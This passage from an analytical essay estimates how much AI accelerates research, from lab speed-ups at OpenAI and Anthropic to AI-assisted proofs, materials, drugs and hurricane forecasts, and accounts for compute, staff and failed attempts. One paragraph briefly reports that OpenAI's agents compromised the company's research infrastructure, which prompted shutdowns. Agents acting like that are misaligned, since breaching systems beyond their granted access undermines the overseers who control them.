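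This applies only to the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the success rate, or they may now try harder ones, which would lower it. Success also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at code for running finished models. Writing that code will limit the speed of a project that needs both. In OpenAI's September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

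OpenAI also reports how long its agents run, which is a weaker measure of productivity than it seems. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Tunguz suggests that this could amount to an AI working around the clock while a person works eight hours. Agent time also includes failed attempts.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company links this to its coding agents but notes that its computing power had "also grown significantly". To use invented figures, if experiments per person rose by 50 percent and computing per person by 40 percent, computing would account for nearly all of the increase, provided the experiments stayed the same size. A fair comparison would need the number of experiments per GPU-hour and some measure of whether researchers learned anything from them.

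A security incident at OpenAI nearly tested how much computing adds to research. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. In August it restricted work on its strongest model class, Astra. Over the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. This resembles replacement funding, since a team that loses one use for its GPUs quickly finds another. The episode shows how easily computing moves between projects, but OpenAI did not report what happened to the research results, so it can't be used to estimate how much computing contributed to them.

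### Better algorithms and more computing

A language model can improve because the company trains it with more computing or because its researchers have found better methods. Researchers call the second source algorithmic progress, and they measure it by how much less computing it takes to reach the same performance. The two multiply:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

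*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute also grew fourfold a year (a hypothetical figure), effective compute would grow 24-fold, and better methods would account for ln 6 / ln 24 ≈ 56 percent of that growth.

Algorithms seem to account for a larger share of progress at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. So if training compute had stayed fixed, Anthropic's models would still have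 improved at a large part of their actual pace.

Compute still matters, and Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need GPUs. A company could keep its final training runs the same size for three years while multiplying the computing it uses for these experiments. Someone who looked only at the training runs would wrongly conclude that its compute had stayed constant.

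Algorithmic progress can't simply be credited to AI either, because it also depends on staff and experimental compute. Ho and colleagues' estimate of that progress dates from 2025, before agents did most of the work that OpenAI describes. Agents did poorly in Epoch AI's test, which suggests that people still supplied many of the ideas in mid-2026.

METR's time horizons also don't separate AI's contribution from that of added staff and compute. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This is strong evidence that the models are improving fast. But the companies that built them were adding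 staff and compute throughout, and a company with a frozen budget would presumably have seen slower improvement.

Converting a time horizon into a research speed-up is also difficult. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, once relied on time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding. They now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is unclear what horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation.

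### One laboratory at twice its old pace

The most direct estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which reviewed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI.

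In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be if other inputs had followed their earlier trends. This figure matches splitting a doubling in speed on a logarithmic scale, with 80 percent attributed to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7) and the rest to everything else, such as faster growth in compute or staff (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Applying the same 80 percent to METR's whole range gives speed-ups from 1.2 to 2.4.

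Anthropic's staff and compute were already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to its earlier pace of progress. If both had stayed fixed, the company would have progressed at less than twice that pace, even with today's agents.

The 1.7 is also closer to a total effect than to a resource-adjusted one, because agents run on GPUs that could have run experiments. Suppose agents use a fifth of the research compute, and compute has a weight of 0.5 (both figures are assumptions). Using the agents' share for experiments instead would have given the laboratory 1.25 times as much compute for experiments, which would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.25^0.5 ≈ 1.12. The speed-up from agents compared with that use of the same chips would be 1.7 / 1.12 ≈ 1.5.

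Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because staff are only one input. If staff have a weight of 0.5, their productivity would have to rise by a factor of 1.7² ≈ 2.9. With the weight of about 0.3 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for team quality in computer vision, it would have to rise nearly sixfold. Employees' reports of large personal speed-ups are therefore compatible with a much smaller effect on the company's progress.

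Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep competitors from using it, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it free access to models. The 80 percent share is the weakest part of the estimate, and the result depends a good deal on it. At 50 percent, AI's factor would be 1.4.

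Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that depends on separating the effect of AI from that of compute. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will reach it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when this is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Whether it has depends on how one reads the policy. The overall pace has roughly doubled and AI is probably the main reason, but if AI has to account for the full doubling, its contribution of a factor of 1.7 is not enough.

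The estimate was so unlikely under the forecasters' model that they had reason to doubt one or the other, and they mostly doubted the model. Three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. All of the forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless the companies deliberately slow down. Extrapolating the recent pace without further acceleration gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the model. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-up gives the middle of 2028.

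These dates depend on whether a shortage of compute will hold back a laboratory full of capable agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. OpenAI, however, expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If compute is half the cost of AI research, Jones's formula caps the speed-up at 1 / 0.5² = 4, however good the agents become. But Jones based the formula's degree of substitution between researchers and compute on human teams, and an excellent researcher with few GPUs may be able to make up for more of the shortage by choosing better experiments.

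## Single discoveries and what they cost

METR could compare Anthropic's progress with the company's own earlier pace. A single discovery has no earlier pace to compare with, because a problem can be solved for the first time only once. The usual substitute is to estimate how long people would have needed without AI, and then subtract the time that extra money alone would have saved.

### Years brought forward

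Suppose mathematicians working without AI have a 2 percent chance of proving a theorem each year. If that chance never changes, the expected wait is 1 / 0.02 = 50 years, so an AI system that finds the proof today brings it forward by 50 years on average.

If the AI project took three times the usual effort, part of the credit belongs to the effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, tripling the effort every year without AI would multiply the yearly chance by 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7 and cut the expected wait to about 29 years. AI then deserves credit for those 29 years and not for the 21 that money could have saved. With p for the starting chance, R for the resource ratio and e for the elasticity:

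years credited to AI = 1 / (p × R^e)

Most AI projects spend their money in weeks, though, and a single burst of spending speeds up a discovery much less than a permanent increase does. One year of R times the usual effort raises the chance of discovery from p to p × R^e in that year only. The extra chance is p × (R^e − 1), and a discovery made because of it comes 1/p years earlier on average. The burst therefore brings the discovery forward by an average of R^e − 1 years, whatever p is. For tripled effort that is about nine months, so more than 49 of the 50 years are due to AI.

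The starting chance matters far more than the elasticity, and it is mostly guesswork. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. The seven problems had been open for a combined total of about 157 years since 2000, so one success implies a chance of about 0.6 percent per problem per year. With only one success, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.016 to 3.5 percent, so the expected wait for a given problem could be anywhere from 28 to 6,000 years.

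The chance also rises as mathematicians develop new tools, and it may be close to 100 percent if somebody already has an unpublished proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

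Alpöge says he had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and that he chose the strategy, which combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas where Alpöge says he has little mastery. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline began on October 6 with a result that OpenAI had published and ended on November 16. The work therefore drew on a rival company's AI research, which is not in any Anthropic budget.

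Alpöge did not disclose how much computing the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The missing figure matters less than it might seem. Suppose the computing cost $50 million and the world normally has the equivalent of 20 mathematicians working on the problem full-time (both figures are invented). At $24,000 a month each, the money would have paid for another 174 mathematicians for a year. That would have raised effort that year to 9.7 times its usual level and, at an elasticity of 0.5, brought the proof forward by about two years.

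The most serious non-AI alternative was a draft by Alessandro Masullo, a young mathematician at Stanford. He had written its 940 pages over 12 years and had shown them to other mathematicians months earlier. His colleague Ravi Vakil made the draft public hours after Alpöge's announcement, a year before Masullo had planned to finish editing it (EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026)). The number theorist Brian Conrad, who has been reviewing the draft, said it was still "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says it has many problems.

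How much credit AI deserves depends almost entirely on whether the argument in Masullo's draft works. If it does, AI brought the proof forward by about a year. If it doesn't, the estimate from the Millennium Prize record is something like 157 years. The expected gain is about 141 years if the argument has a 10 percent chance of working, and about 17 years if it has a 90 percent chance.

Forecasts can't show how much sooner the proof came because of AI, since they already allowed for AI. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The gap between those dates and 2026 measures how much faster AI improved than people expected. A forecast that assumed no AI would have given a later date.

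### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI published more about the resources it used to solve another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof has passed a formal check in Lean.

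OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's work on the problem. On September 1 the company heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. When about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group of agents to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking took another 17 hours.

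The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, the units of text that a model writes, and all the attempts, including those on other problems, used 300 billion. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)). Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, so counting only that problem would leave out more than half of the spending. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model.

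Without AI, $6.5 million would have paid for about 23 mathematicians for a year. If 20 were already working on the problem (a made-up figure), the money would have brought a solution forward by about half a year. The solution could otherwise have taken decades or centuries, and the rest of the time saved is due to AI.

OpenAI's share is much smaller, because another team was close to a solution. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year with both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On November 20 they announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes. Measured against that date, OpenAI's spending brought the result forward by about ten weeks, or somewhat more if the published proof helped the other team.

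The rumor also contributed, because a company that knows someone has solved a problem knows where to spend. Willison compares this to software security, where a rumor of a flaw is now enough for others to find it. OpenAI says it did not look at the other team's data but can't rule out that anonymized data from the team's use of its products helped improve its models.

### Counting the failures

The cost of a success should include the attempts that failed:

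cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It estimated that each solution cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of an earlier model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called the total number of problems attempted "the missing number" and proposed a test in which researchers fix the list of problems beforehand and count every failure.

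Two months later OpenAI did report how many problems it had tried. It had given the model about 4,000 and released 722 papers with results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results took a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), so people mainly chose the problems and examined the answers.

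The model succeeded on about 9 percent of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result to about $1,100 to $10,800. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions, which would put the cost per full solution at $1,700 to $17,100.

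| OpenAI result | Cost per result without failures | Attempts | Cost per result with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, August | Up to $2,000 | Not published | About $21,500, if 9 percent succeeded |
| 372 problems, October | $100 to $1,000 | About 4,000 | $1,100 to $10,800 |
| Navier–Stokes, September | $6.5 million | All open Millennium problems and a few others | $15 million, which also paid for the result without viscosity |

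Even the highest figure for October, $17,100, would pay for only about three weeks of a mathematician's time at $150 an hour, and few people solve an open research problem that quickly. The table leaves out the labor of reading 722 papers. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. But 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which saves reviewers much of the checking.

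In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used $100,000 of tokens to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods, prompting the model to look for hard findings and ignore easy ones. The same money would pay for about four months of one cryptographer's time.

In November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one paper contains a new attack and three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack is a fast quantum algorithm for certain structured problems and does not break the current US standards. The three supporting papers also give some idea of where attacks fail.

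The wait without AI may have been shorter here than for the Millennium problems, because people were already working toward the same goal. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve a central lattice problem, but within eight days other researchers found an error that he could not fix. If such efforts had a 5 percent chance of success each year (a guess), the expected wait was 20 years. Finding an attack early also has a different value from proving a theorem early, because it gives engineers time to replace vulnerable systems.

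### Problems that suit the model

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude through a paper in theoretical particle physics. In *Vibe physics*, he reports that the work took two weeks instead of the usual year, with 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and just over 40 hours of computing on an ordinary processor. The tokens would have cost $1,800 at GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million, which is probably too high for this mix of input and output tokens. Claude made enough careless errors that Schwartz considered his own expertise essential for catching them.

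Schwartz also describes choosing problems that suit the model. This is sensible for a scientist who wants results, but it raises the success rate without showing how the model would do on the problems science most needs solved. Suppose one important problem in ten suits a model, and the model solves 40 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would solve 40 percent of the problems on a list that experts picked to suit it, but 8.5 percent of all important problems. If the 26-fold speed-up applied to a tenth of a physicist's projects and the others took as long as before, total output would rise by only 11 percent.

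In February 2026, 11 leading mathematicians tried to remove this bias with a test called First Proof. They set ten research problems and gave everyone a week to solve them with AI. OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs took part, with mixed results (Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). After the project's first official round, Howlett described language models as useful but deeply flawed assistants (*AI gets a C on its hardest math test yet*). Both rounds came before the models behind the fall's results, so the grade is out of date, but it is still better to have outsiders set the problems.

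Two newer pieces of evidence suggest that selection doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's October release includes solutions to 90 (18 percent) of the 500 problems on an outside list of the most important open ones, although AI models did the ranking. The Riemann hypothesis is the problem that people named most often in advance as a test of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that it was reasonable to ask whether AI's earlier successes were just famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that it isn't reasonable to ask this about the Riemann hypothesis.

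Mathematics as a whole may still suit AI better than most sciences do, because agents have so far done best where they could check their results quickly.

### Six months of research in one run

Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, makes Kosmos, a system that works on a scientist's question and dataset for up to 12 hours. Based on two estimates, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that one run does about six months of a researcher's work.

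The lower estimate comes from counting tasks. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. Mitchener and colleagues allow 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, which gives 375 + 332 = 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. More than half of that is reading, but a scientist would not read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. One who read 100 and ran 50 analyses (invented figures) would need 125 hours, or about three weeks. Under this method, reading more irrelevant papers would also raise the estimate of how much research a system had done.

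The higher estimate, 6.14 months, is the average of seven answers from academic groups that worked with the company and judged how long the findings would have taken them. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. The groups' estimates roughly doubled between the fifth and twentieth cycles of a run, so four times as many cycles produced about twice as much work, an elasticity of about 0.5. However, the number of findings the groups considered valuable grew in proportion to the number of cycles.

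Scientists also have to check what Kosmos produces. Experts examined 102 statements from three reports and found 79 percent accurate. The rate was 86 percent for data analyses but only 58 percent for statements that combined results into an interpretation, which is usually what a scientist wants from a report. Assuming an hour per statement, checking the three or four reports from a run would take 100 to 140 hours, or up to 0.8 months.

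Doing six months of labor does not necessarily bring a discovery forward by six months. Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight repeat findings that people had already made, so Kosmos did not bring them forward. This was deliberate, because a known answer is a good test of the system. In one case, Kosmos analyzed measurements from the brains of 17 mice and reached almost the same conclusions as the scientists who had run the experiment. The other four findings were new, but they too started from data that people had paid to collect, and its owners might have found the same things within months. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many other runs found nothing of value.

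### New materials and what chemists made of them

The main dispute in materials science was over whether anyone had discovered anything. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). It depended on conventional simulation, because researchers checked its suggestions with quantum-mechanical calculations and trained it on the results, including the failures. The share of suggestions that proved stable rose from under 6 percent in the first round to over 80 percent in the last. With the same number of simulations, the first-round network would therefore have found fewer than a thirteenth as many stable crystals. That is a large effect of AI at fixed compute, but it applies to predictions, not usable materials.

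Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which supports the predictions but also shows that chemists were finding some of these materials without GNoME. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many contained scarce radioactive elements, and others were slight variations on known compounds.

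The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make 58 predicted compounds in 2023. Its developers reported 41 successes in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent. Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements randomly share the same positions, while the predictions had assumed an orderly arrangement. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

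If the critics are right, the laboratory found no new materials, so it has no cost per discovery to calculate, however little each experiment cost. It still made dozens of powders without a person at the bench, and that ability could be useful for other targets. An analyst should credit it with faster synthesis, measured against a chemist with the same equipment, rather than with 41 discoveries.

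### Drug candidates in trials

A placebo-controlled trial measures a drug's effect but not how much AI contributed to the drug's discovery. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20 (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the true difference could be much smaller.

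Measuring AI's part requires looking at the steps before the trial. Insilico reports that 22 drug candidates took an average of 13 months to go from the start of a project to being ready for safety studies, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. An approved drug would then arrive one and a half to three years earlier. The average leaves out projects that never produced a candidate, and the comparison figure comes from companies with different budgets and targets.

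In drug discovery, the success rate in trials matters as much as speed. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the historical average. About 40 percent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. This is roughly the same as for other drugs, though the sample was small. AI seems to help more with making molecules that are safe and behave well in the body than with choosing the right biological target. Some of the first-phase advantage could also come from selection, if AI companies prefer targets already shown to be safe.

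Newer models may make the early steps cheaper still. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical of such projects, so a laboratory would need to test three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten. Specialists already use AI design programs, so this compares Claude with the best current practice rather than with work done without AI.

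### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting comes closest to having a control group for a single AI system. Forecasters publish their predictions before a storm arrives, so nobody can leave out the failures, and the AI's predictions can be compared with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the same storms. In 2026, through September 6, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30 percent five days ahead, and predicted storm strength about as well (Michael Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

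The official forecast already benefits from AI, because the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. The 30 percent therefore probably understates what AI adds. Forecasters still contribute substantially by weighing the models against one another and deciding on warnings.

Forecasting also has a known rate of progress without AI, so we can estimate how many years sooner AI brought an advance without guessing a starting chance. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that weather forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, from better simulations, more observations and faster computers. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.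 If hurricane forecasts normally improve at the same rate as weather forecasts in general, this one-day gain equals about ten years of progress without AI.

At an elasticity of 0.5, tripling the budget for conventional forecasting would have produced the same gain in about six years. If DeepMind's project used three times the resources, those six years are AI's share. The model probably needed far less, since AI weather models cost little to run. But it learned from decades of publicly funded observations and simulations, as AlphaFold learned from an existing archive of protein structures.
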